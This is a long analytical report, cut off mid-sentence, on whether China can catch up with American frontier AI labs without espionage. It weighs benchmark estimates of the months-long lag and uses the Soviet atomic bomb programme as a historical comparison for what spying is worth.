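# Whether a lagging nation can catch up on AGI without espionage, and how openly released models lower the cost

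## The question and what it turns on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Companies in the United States and China are trying to build it, and the American ones are ahead. Some analysts think a country in second place can catch up lawfully, through its own research, others' published work and models that anyone may download. Others think it would fall far behind unless its spies obtained the leader's secrets. The disagreement matters to governments because tighter laboratory security would delay a rival only a little if lawful learning is enough, but poor security could erase the leading country's whole lead if it isn't.

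The same dispute could arise between any leader and any follower, but nearly all the evidence concerns the United States and China. The frontier is the highest level of capability that any model has reached at a given date. According to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026), the three American companies contesting it are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia are behind them. China has dozens of developers. The best known abroad are DeepSeek, which grew out of a side project at a hedge fund; Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), which grew out of Tsinghua University; and Moonshot AI. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei also have model families, as does Meituan, a food-delivery company that trained its LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips. In September 2026, *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S.* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) reported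 that Chinese companies were rapidly closing in on the American lead. Gul writes that commentators now argue over whether to measure the gap in weeks or months.

### How developers make a model and release it

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pre-training, the first and expensive stage, the developer has the model predict each next token (a short word or a piece of one) in a vast body of text, and adjusts the weights after every batch to reduce its errors. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is poor at following instructions. In post-training, the developer trains it on examples of good answers, then has it attempt problems in areas such as programming or mathematics and reinforces whatever led to the successful attempts.

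Both stages use computing power, or compute, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single additions and multiplications that a chip performs. A common rule of thumb for pre-training is

compute ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

so a model with 100 billion weights and 20 trillion tokens of text needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Performance rises at predictable rates as models, datasets and compute grow. Many leaders of the frontier labs expect these "scaling laws" to go on holding, according to Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, and if they do, superintelligence (AI that surpasses people in every field) could be three to five years off. The other source of progress is better methods, which get more capability out of the same compute. A follower can copy a method from a good description of it. It can't copy a data centre that way, and a fair amount of the dispute comes down to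 which of the two matters more.

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file can run it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access over the internet, while the developer of an open-weight model publishes them for anyone to download, run and alter. A developer may also release nothing, in which case outsiders may not know the model exists. People often loosely call open-weight models "open source". MERICS's *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* explains that their developers usually keep back the training code and data, so others can build on the models but cannot recreate them.

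The leading American models are mostly closed and the leading Chinese ones mostly open, with exceptions on both sides. MERICS found that many Chinese companies release slightly older models openly but keep their most advanced commercial ones closed. Being behind gives a developer a reason to release its models openly. *China's Structural Advantage in Open Source AI* describes open release as a tried strategy for catching up and reducing the leader's advantage, and cites Meta as an American example because it was also behind when it released its Llama models.

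### What "catching up" can mean

Suppose the leader first reaches some level of capability *c* at the date L(c), and the follower reaches it at F(c). The lag at that level is F(c) − L(c). People then use "catching up" for three different things:

- **Matching.** The follower reaches, at some later date, a level that the leader reached before it.
- **Shortening the lag.** F(c) − L(c) gets smaller as *c* rises.
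- **Overtaking.** The follower arrives first, so that F(c) is earlier than L(c).

A country that always trailed by exactly eight months would eventually match each of the leader's advances, but it would never shorten its lag or overtake. Whether that is good enough depends on what the leader could do with eight months. Copying alone, lawful or not, takes a follower no further than the thing it copies, so overtaking also requires something of its own, such as better ideas or more machines. A follower may also overtake in some fields and not others. Gul doubts that any one Chinese company will beat the American labs on every measure and expects different companies to pull ahead in different fields, as ByteDance has with its video generator Seedance.

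The claim that a follower can do without espionage mainly means that it could reach AGI without stealing, soon enough after the leader that the delay would not be fatal. Spying could still be useful even if this claim is true. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that the Soviet Union could have built its atomic bomb within a few years without spies, but that the small gain in speed from spying may have mattered strategically.

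### Four routes by which a follower learns

The most ordinary way for a lagging nation to learn without espionage is from published work. Much of the basic research on language models came out as public papers and code, which is why, according to MERICS, most top models have very similar architectures. A lagging nation can also build on openly released models. Early Chinese models such as Baichuan's and 01.AI's Yi series used the architecture of Meta's Llama.

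A follower can also use a rival's paid service and train its own model on the answers, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, of doing this on a large scale, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made similar reports. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* treats distillation as probably only part of the explanation for Chinese performance, since the Chinese labs also publish technical reports with real innovations. If espionage means covertly and unlawfully obtaining information that its owner keeps secret, most distillation falls outside it, because developers sell the answers. But the follower hardly has the leader's consent, since American developers forbid distillation in their terms of use and a lab may disguise its accounts to do it.

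The remaining option is theft, either of a finished model's weights or of the methods behind it. Stealing the weights avoids the whole cost of training. A thief who steals the methods still has to train a model, but can use them again for the next one.

Hiring can fall into more than one of these categories. An engineer who takes files to a new employer has stolen something, but one who only remembers what worked and what didn't usually hasn't, or at least theft is much harder to prove. *High Stakes for Nations in the Great AI Race* describes secretive American companies spending huge sums to recruit people who might know a competitor's "secret sauce", so knowledge spreads slowly between them. It spreads faster in China's more open industry.

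### The argument that a follower need not steal

Set out as premises, the argument runs like this:

1. The lag is short. The follower reaches each level of capability months after the leader, not years.
2. Most of the knowledge spreads lawfully, through papers, code, conversation and changes of job, even when companies try to keep it in.
3. Matching costs less than leading, because the follower knows that the thing can be done and can skip many of the leader's failed experiments.
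4. Open models, and the outputs of closed ones, supply much of what the follower cannot read in a paper.
5. The follower has enough compute to train and run models at the level in question.
6. The lead does not grow out of reach near AGI, when AI systems themselves do more and more of the research.

The short lag is an observation about the present, which premises 2 to 4 are meant to explain. These three can partly substitute for one another, though nothing can substitute for compute. If labs stopped publishing altogether, for example, others might still learn much of the knowledge from open models. The inference from today's lag to the lag at AGI depends on premise 6, so if that premise is false, the conclusion fails even if the other five are true today.

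Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case that catching up would probably require espionage in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. His chapter *Lock Down the Labs* starts from an estimate that better methods make compute roughly three times as effective each year. If kept secret, a few years of such gains could give a lab the equivalent of a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger. Open models were good in 2024, he argued, because everybody had published everything until a couple of years earlier. The leading labs had since stopped, so he expected the gaps between countries, and between closed and open models, to widen a great deal, with American labs years ahead by default. He thought the likeliest way for China to stay competitive was for those labs to fail to protect their secrets.

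Aschenbrenner accepts that China could have the machines. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a later chapter, he judged that the chips China could already make were good enough and that it might well build power stations faster than the United States, so its path was to "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms". But he rejects premise 6, because if AI automates AI research and progress suddenly speeds up, a lead of months might be decisive, and a country far behind could start the same process by stealing the weights of the automated researcher at that moment.

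Other doubters have nearly the opposite worry. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* considers which hard step the United States could stop China from reproducing. It sets aside the software that developers build around models, as too cheap and easy to copy, and turns to chips. Brookings likewise expects Chinese developers to trail in compute for the foreseeable future. If compute is the real obstacle, stolen methods would not remove it. Stolen weights would spare a follower the cost of training, but it would still need chips to run the model at scale. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes more generally that spying probably matters less if sheer scale drives progress than if it doesn't.

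Events since 2024 don't clearly settle the question. The public debate is about a lag of weeks or months, whereas Aschenbrenner forecast a lead of years. But his forecast assumed that the labs would keep their secrets, and he also predicted that they wouldn't. He quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed that China was already getting nightly downloads of the American labs' research and code. A short lag could therefore result from either effective lawful learning or leaks from the labs. Distinguishing between these explanations requires judging whether lawful routes alone could account for the lag.

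*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a widely read essay published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026 by Tal Feldman and Jake Sullivan, US National Security Adviser from 2021 to 2025, does not make that distinction. Sullivan and Feldman ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off, whether catching up is easy or hard, and whether China is racing for the frontier. Two answers to each question give eight possible worlds. They count catching up as easy if rivals can copy breakthroughs quickly through espionage, leaked weights, distillation or clever training on older hardware, and as hard if frontier capability depends on the resources behind the model, including chips, data, talent and institutional experience. The "easy" category therefore includes both a world in which China keeps pace by stealing and one in which it keeps pace by reading published research and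 downloading open models, although better security would help only in the first.

Sullivan and Feldman do recognize that, for chips, it matters why catching up is easy. Export controls on chips are essentially useless if China has built a good alternative to American hardware, but they still delay China if it is catching up through theft, distillation or the spread of know-how. Sullivan and Feldman don't say which explanation is right. They advise governments to choose the most likely one, prepare for the worst and watch how quickly rivals replicate new capabilities.

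### Whether China is trying to reach AGI

Sources disagree about whether China has committed to pursuing AGI. Its 15th Five-Year Plan, of March 2026, commits to "explore" paths towards AGI. Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document, but reads "explore" as a hedge. The commitment takes up less than half a sentence in some 140 pages, according to *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A commenter there objected that the Chinese term has been in AI plans since 2017 and may only mean "general-purpose AI". Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, argues that it is no longer safe to read the term that way, because the new plan lists general-purpose large models separately.

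Most of China's plan is about putting AI to use. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* finds that the plan favours broad deployment over an exclusive focus on the frontier. In *China's AI Strategy*, the Chinese scholar Di says the national approach puts practical applications ahead of speculative breakthroughs. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", where "AGI-pilled" is slang for being convinced that AGI is coming and will change everything. The Jamestown Foundation (2025) disagrees, arguing that the party-state now sees general intelligence as both attainable and necessary.

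The companies are more open about their aims. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute said in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) that DeepSeek and Moonshot both give AGI as their goal, and that Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, calls AI that improves its own development a critical pathway to AGI, according to a November report, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits* (Li, 2026). Some of these statements may be aimed at investors. When Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, declared AGI a certainty, Afra thought he meant it, in *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled*, but the editor introducing the piece suspected that the jump in Alibaba's share price better explained the declaration.

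Chinese researchers also tend to mean something different by "AGI". Many expect general intelligence to need a body, with robots learning from the physical world, and *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) found top state-funded institutes exploring that approach. But a lab can build much of what an American would recognise as a step towards AGI without using the term. Qian's example is MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial but which said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code.

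If China has not been trying very hard, its present lag makes catching up look harder than it is, and the lag could shrink once the effort grows. Sullivan and Feldman think China would switch to racing almost overnight if the United States reached superintelligence. Aschenbrenner applied the same reasoning to spying in 2024, when he thought Beijing was probably not yet convinced about AGI and so had not yet made its most extreme efforts to steal it.

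## How far behind the second-place developer is

The argument that a lagging nation can catch up without espionage starts from the premise that it is months behind rather than years. Whether a lag counts as short depends partly on how long the second-place developer usually takes to match the first, and earlier technology races give some idea of that.

### Gaps in earlier races

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed when countries first acquired six technologies of military or symbolic importance. The United States and the Soviet Union were the first two countries to acquire each one.

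| Technology | First | Second | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 or 1955 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
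| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

Half of these gaps are four months or less and the other half three years or more, so the average of 26 months doesn't describe any of them well. Bostrom inferred only that lags of a few months to a few years are typical.

Bostrom puts the Soviet lag on the fusion bomb at 36 months, counting to the 1955 test of the first "true" Soviet fusion bomb. Counting to the 1953 test, the first Soviet test to involve fusion reactions, would give about nine months. He warned that such gaps are often somewhat arbitrary because they depend on which capabilities one treats as equivalent, and the same problem arises with AI.

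The table is also a poor guide to what a follower can do lawfully. Bostrom notes that espionage, as well as public information, helped the follower in many cases. The Soviet fission bomb is the famous example. The United States and the Soviet Union were also superpowers, both trying hard. Britain's first fission bomb came seven years after the American one, and China's nineteen years after.

Another of Bostrom's examples involves no spying. British government cryptographers worked out the main ideas of public-key cryptography in the early 1970s and kept them secret. Academics then found the same ideas independently and published them in 1976 and 1978. The academics were a few years behind without knowing that anybody was ahead, and they needed no new physical infrastructure, so the case resembles AI research a bit more than a missile programme does.

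Bostrom thought large software projects might be even closer together, but he found it hard to give typical lags because developers release software in instalments and competing products do different things. In *Superintelligence 7*, notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book, Grace (2014) listed the gaps between modern software projects as a question for further research. Standardised tests now allow rough estimates of the gaps between AI models.

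### Converting scores into months

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score many models. A single benchmark is not much use for measuring a lag over several years, because early models score close to zero on a hard one and later models all score close to 100% on an easy one. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. It assigns each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, so that

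expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise from there. Epoch chooses the combination of all these numbers that best reproduces the models' actual scores. Nobody has to decide how much each benchmark should count, and the models don't all have to take the same tests. On this scale GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025.

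Epoch AI measures the Chinese lag on a given day by taking the best Chinese score so far and counting the time since the best American model last scored no higher, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. The first Chinese model to surpass GPT-4 appeared in May 2024, a lag of 14 months and the longest in Epoch's data, which run from 2023 to the end of 2025. The shortest lag was four months and the average was seven. Every model at the frontier in that period was American.

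The lag grows by a day every day until China releases a better model, then drops suddenly. A figure quoted on the day of a big Chinese release is therefore usually lower than the average lag.

Small changes in the scores can also change the measured lag a lot. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI's best Chinese score was 145.3. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had 146.8, just too far ahead to count as equal under the one-point rule, so the lag was about seven and a half months when DeepSeek released V3.2 on 1 December. By May 2026, Epoch had used more data to re-estimate the same models' scores, to 146.5 for V3.2 and 147.3 for o3. Under the same rule, V3.2 now matches both o3 and xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, and the lag on 1 December falls to about four months.

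### Estimates from 2026

Several groups published newer estimates in 2026. Epoch compared open-weight models with closed ones, which, with a few exceptions on each side, means comparing Chinese models with American ones.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models and places them on a similar scale, on which 400 points mean a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and followed with *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) in July. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compared open and closed models on hacking tasks, according to Clark's *Import AI 465* (2026). In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous writer scaling01 (2026) estimated the lag of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on two indexes.

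| Follower | Tests | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open model, January to May | ECI | 4, or 6 under a stricter rule | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April | CAISI's suite | about 8 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, June | CAISI's suite | about 6 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking tasks | 4 to 7 | Clark |
| Kimi K3, July | ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 | scaling01 |
| Kimi K3, July | Artificial Analysis Index | 1.2 to 1.6 | scaling01 |

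DeepSeek estimated that V4 was three to six months behind the leading models. All of these estimates are far shorter than the gap of years that Aschenbrenner expected in 2024, but the largest is more than five times the smallest.

Part of the spread comes from the rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another. Epoch AI recalculated its index on many random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of them. This lenient rule produces the four-month figure. Requiring the open model's actual score to be higher raises the average lag to six months.

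The choice of tests matters at least as much. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, gives 58% of the weight in its index to agentic tasks and short programming problems, according to scaling01, who thinks the index measures everyday usefulness rather than general capability. Kimi K3 does especially well on such tasks. CAISI's suite, by contrast, includes an unpublished programming benchmark that CAISI built itself.

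News reports often give the gap as a percentage. Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7% in 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, after 9% in May and an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). These percentages can't be converted into months. If two models score 98% and 99% on an old test, the gap is about 1% whether the weaker model is a week or a year behind. The average gap across many tests also shrinks as more of the tests become easy for all models.

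Even on the ECI, which has no upper limit, a lag can look larger in points than in months. The open models in Epoch's comparison trailed by eight points on average. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are also about eight points apart, and OpenAI released them eight and a half months apart, yet the measured lag was only four to six months. The American frontier had risen unevenly. It was at about 150 in early November 2025, jumped to 153 with Google's Gemini 3 Pro later that month, and was above 159 by the end of April. An open model that reached 151 or 152 in April matched the frontier of only five months earlier, but the frontier had since risen well above that score.

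### Kimi K3 and Mythos Preview

Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights, on 16 July 2026. Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) the next day. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional view of a six-to-eight-month lag, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Fortune (2026) called K3 a Mythos-level model that had arrived months ahead of schedule.

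Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It published the model's score only on its own version of the index, and scaling01 converts that score to an ECI of about 161, with a 90% interval from 158 to 166. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released 37 days before Kimi K3, has an ECI of 160. For K3, scaling01 first estimated 158.3 from its Artificial Analysis score, then calculated a preliminary 155.5 (interval 153.9 to 158.2) after Epoch had run some of its own benchmarks.

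K3 scores 155.5, which puts it between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March. The American frontier passed K3's level between 4.4 and 5.3 months before K3 came out. This is what people usually mean by the lag, and scaling01 calls it the backward-looking gap.

Mythos Preview plays no part in that calculation. If it had scored 171 instead of 161, the backward-looking gap would still be about five months, because the question is only when the leader passed the level where the follower is now. A government worried about what the leader can already do would want to know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. That is the forward-looking gap:

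forward gap = time since the leader reached the level + (points still missing ÷ follower's points per year)

K3 came out 3.3 months after Mythos Preview and scored 5.5 points lower. scaling01 estimates that Moonshot gains 13.8 points a year, so closing the gap would take another 4.8 months, which would put Moonshot about eight months behind in total. Anthropic, at 25 points a year, would gain 5.5 points in 2.6 months. If Mythos Preview had scored 171, the forward gap would have been almost 17 months.

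scaling01 fits trend lines instead of starting from K3's own score, and gets similar results. Moonshot should reach 161 on about 23 December 2026 and Z.ai on about 31 December, giving forward gaps of 8.6 and 8.8 months. The trend for the best Chinese models taken together is slower, and reaches 161 only in March 2027, after 11 months. Z.ai's own forecast is close to the first pair of dates. Its chief executive told Elon Musk in June that its GLM series would be "Mythos-class" before the first quarter of 2027, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Template-driven GLM-5.2 design system wins through stable frontend patterns*.

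These gap estimates are quite sensitive to K3's score. If its true score were 158.3, as first estimated, the last American frontier model at or below its level would be the one just before Mythos Preview. The backward gap would then be 3.3 months, and the forward gap would fall to between five and six months. A difference of three points, roughly the width of the uncertainty, therefore determines whether the follower is close behind or needs most of a year to catch up.

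There is little sign that K3 broke the trend, though. The blogger thezvi points out in *On Kimi K3* that K3's unofficial ECI is exactly on the existing Chinese trend line, and that the model does better on benchmarks than in practice.

### Whether the scores overstate Chinese models

The most common objection to estimates of a short lag is that developers tune their models to well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI accepts that its estimate probably understates the gap for this reason, since open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, it placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, which would make it at most two months behind Anthropic. But CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, CAISI's unpublished programming test.

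PortBench asks a model to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. CAISI's results for it, and for some public benchmarks, were as follows (percentages):

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming, public) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (programming, private) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
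| GPQA Diamond (science, public) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics, public) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| ExploitBench (hacking, public) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

The two programming rows are weaker evidence of tuning than they first appear, because scores near the top of a scale bunch together. It is fairer to compare the odds of success, which are the score divided by its distance from 100. GPT-5.5's odds are 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on the public test and five times on the private one. Mythos Preview's ratio also rises, from 2.8 to 5.6, while Opus 4.8's is 2.2 on both. The gap widens on the private test for only two of the three American models, which suggests that tuning is real but doesn't explain everything. GLM-5.2 is also far behind on ExploitBench, even though that test is public.

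An evaluator can also underrate an unfamiliar model by running it badly. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. CAISI used the prompt and checked its setup by reproducing Z.ai's published results on two benchmarks, so such errors probably account for little of the difference.

### Narrow gaps in coding and wide ones elsewhere

The lag also varies too widely between fields for a single number to describe it. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 ranked first in web-page coding by human preference, with 1,679 points to Fable 5's 1,631. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of expert-level mathematics, K3 got about 39% while some American models got close to 90%. scaling01 notes that on FrontierMath K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old by then.

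The benchmarks Moonshot chose could not have shown this. K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks in the announcement, and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. By scaling01's count, 24 of the 35 tested vision or work as an agent, none seriously tested mathematics, and none tested hacking, biology or chemistry at all.

The two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested K3's hacking in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The model tried to attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two most reliable closed models succeeded in six and seven. On ExploitBench, where models develop attacks on the software engine inside the Chrome browser, K3 gained the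 ability to run code of its choice in none of the 41 tasks, compared with about 20 for the best models.

Clark reports a similar pattern in UK AISI's earlier work. On short, narrow hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 was closest to Claude Opus 4.6, which was released 4.3 months earlier, but the gap was longer on extended attacks. On those, scaling01 puts GLM-5.2 only level with Opus 4.5, a lag of nearly seven months.

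To reach AGI, a developer has to catch up in its weak fields as well as its strong ones, so its longest lags matter most. Programming may matter more for speeding up AI research. scaling01 observes that K3 is at the frontier, with Fable 5, in writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, which helps researchers test new ideas faster. A follower that is only slightly behind in that skill might be better placed than its average lag suggests.

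In July 2026 scaling01 found it odd that, if the best Chinese models were really level with American ones, none had produced a scientific breakthrough, such as solving an open problem in mathematics. The lack of breakthroughs fits the low FrontierMath scores, but it could also mean that fewer people were using Chinese models on such problems.

### Unreleased models

Every estimate so far compares release or announcement dates, but labs have their models for some time before the public hears of them. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch. Epoch AI's second reason why its estimate may be too low is that leading closed labs sometimes hold back their strongest models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. scaling01 suspects that K3's apparent catch-up in July mostly reflected such delays, and thinks that more thorough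 safety testing in American labs could add another month to the real gap.

Chinese labs also have their models for some time before release, so the measured lag is off only by the difference between the American and Chinese delays. If Anthropic held a model for six weeks and Moonshot held one for two, the true lag would be four weeks longer than the measured one. Moonshot's delay is not public. But a measured lag of five months would mean a true lag of years only if American labs were holding back models for a very long time while competing with each other for customers.

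The American labs released stronger models in the autumn. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them in November on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, biology and finance. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering, so even the leading model's abilities are uneven.

In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the state-owned China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could drop to as much as nine months behind because of export controls, Chinese chips that are still maturing, and a crackdown on distillation. The two reports are compatible, since the 3% describes the present gap and Ahmed's figure is a forecast.

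## What espionage is worth to a follower

Lawful learning could explain a lag of a few months, and so could theft. Outsiders can't observe how much Chinese labs have stolen, but they can ask how much difference theft would make. The value of espionage to a follower is the time it saves compared with what would have happened anyway:

time saved = date of success without espionage − date of success with espionage

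The same comparison works for money or output.

A follower can rely heavily on stolen information and still save little time. A stolen report saves a month if the follower's own scientists would have had the same idea a month later, and it may save nothing if another part of the project is further behind. Suppose a bomb needs a design, which takes five years, and plutonium, which takes four, and separate teams work on both at once. The bomb takes five years. If spies cut the design work to one year, the bomb still takes four because of the plutonium, so stealing four years of design work saves only one year.

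### The first Soviet atomic bomb

Soviet nuclear physics was strong before the Soviet Union entered the war. In 1939 Yakov Zel'dovich and Yulii Khariton calculated how a nuclear chain reaction would proceed, and by 1940 a commission of the Academy of Sciences was studying uranium. The later dates come from Chernyshev (2025), a scientist at Russia's nuclear weapons centre, whose account is patriotic in tone but detailed about what the project lacked.

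| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1941 | First intelligence on British atomic research reaches Moscow |
| September 1942 | Stalin orders physicists to resume work on uranium |
| April 1943 | Igor Kurchatov takes charge of a new laboratory for the project |
| August 1945 | Two weeks after Hiroshima, Moscow sets up a committee under Lavrentiy Beria to run a crash programme |
| December 1946 | The first Soviet reactor starts |
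| June 1948 | The first reactor for producing plutonium starts |
| December 1948 | A plant for extracting the plutonium opens |
| 29 August 1949 | The first Soviet bomb explodes |

The two most important spies were Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall. Fuchs, a German-born communist who had fled to Britain, joined the American bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in 1944 as part of a British delegation. Hall, an American physicist, offered the Soviets his help in New York the same year, aged 19. Fuchs and Hall separately gave Moscow the design of the plutonium implosion bomb, in which ordinary explosives squeeze plutonium until a chain reaction starts. Both also reported on how the Americans separated uranium-235, the rare form that can fuel a bomb, from ordinary uranium. In total, Soviet spies sent home about 10,000 pages of technical material from the American project.

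The implosion design was especially valuable because the Soviets were short of uranium, and the Western allies had tried to corner the world's supply of good ore. The simplest kind of bomb needs a lot of uranium-235, which would have been slow and expensive to separate from the Soviets' poor ore. A reactor can turn ordinary uranium into plutonium, but a plutonium bomb needs the implosion design. Stealing that design therefore helped the Soviets get round their shortage. Stolen AI methods that reduce the need for compute could similarly help a country short of chips.

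Soviet scientists had to check the intelligence reports before building from them, because the papers might have been disinformation and the project's leaders had reason to expect execution if the first test failed. Kurchatov compared the reports with Soviet results, and having the same design from two sources helped. The bomb laboratory then set off more than 100 tons of explosives in experiments, according to Chernyshev. The historian Michael Gordin argues in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009) that the checking took so much effort that spying may not have saved any time, though it surely removed a lot of uncertainty. But checking a design is usually easier than inventing one, so it seems likely that spying saved some time.

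### What the spies could not supply

Soviet mines produced only 2 tons of uranium ore concentrate in 1944 and 7 tons in 1945. The first Soviet reactor needed about 48 tons of uranium metal and oxide, and the first production reactor needed 150 tons of uranium and over 1,000 tons of very pure graphite. Much of the early uranium came from defeated Germany. Kurchatov told Khariton that one shipment of 100 tons let the reactor start several years earlier. That is at least as much time as most historians think the spies saved.

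The Soviet nuclear programme was also short of people. At the end of 1945 the country had about 140 physicists working on nuclear problems and just over 100 radiochemists in the relevant institutes. The government created new university faculties, which produced 760 specialists for the programme in 1949, and it brought in about 250 Germans. Building the plutonium works in the Urals took 45,000 workers.

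The timetable suggests that the pace depended mostly on this industrial effort. The Americans took 31 months to get from their first reactor, in December 1942, to their first bomb, in July 1945. The Soviets took 32 months for the same stage, even though they had the American design before they started. The plutonium for their bomb was ready only in August 1949, the month of the test. But the Soviet Union was far poorer than the United States and had just lost 27 million people in the war, so without the stolen material it might well have taken longer.

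### How much sooner the Soviet bomb came

David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one, which means espionage would have saved it two to three years. Most other estimates are one to two years. All of these are informed judgements that can't be tested.

Soviet progress with uranium gives some support to Holloway's dates. Chernyshev reports that Soviet plants could produce tens of kilograms of highly enriched uranium by 1950, and that the first Soviet bomb to use it exploded in 1951. If Soviet scientists had failed to make the plutonium design work, they could have built a simple uranium bomb at about that time. But spies had also helped with uranium enrichment, so a project without any intelligence might have needed a bit longer.

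The American nuclear monopoly lasted just over four years. If spying saved the Soviets one year, it shortened the monopoly by about a fifth, from about five years. If it saved them three years, it shortened the monopoly by about two-fifths, from about seven.

Holloway thinks the wartime intelligence would have mattered more if Soviet leaders had taken it seriously sooner. Chernyshev calls it paramount until 1945, but doubts that an earlier crash programme would have brought the bomb much closer, because the country had no uranium. The shortage was real, but leaders who believed the reports could also have started a serious search for ore sooner. Knowing what to build can help a government speed up the industrial side of a project.

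A year or two may also matter a lot politically. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but agreed in 1950. Some historians think he changed his mind partly because he expected the Soviet bomb to keep the Americans out.

### When the stolen design is wrong

Fuchs also attended a secret conference in April 1946 on the American plans for a hydrogen bomb. *The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990) examines what he could have learned there, using a declassified 1952 memorandum by Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos. The plan then was to use an atomic bomb to ignite one end of a container of liquid deuterium, a form of hydrogen, and let the reaction spread. Calculations in 1950 showed that igniting the fuel would take far more tritium, a very expensive form of hydrogen, than the designers had assumed, and that the reaction would probably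 die out.

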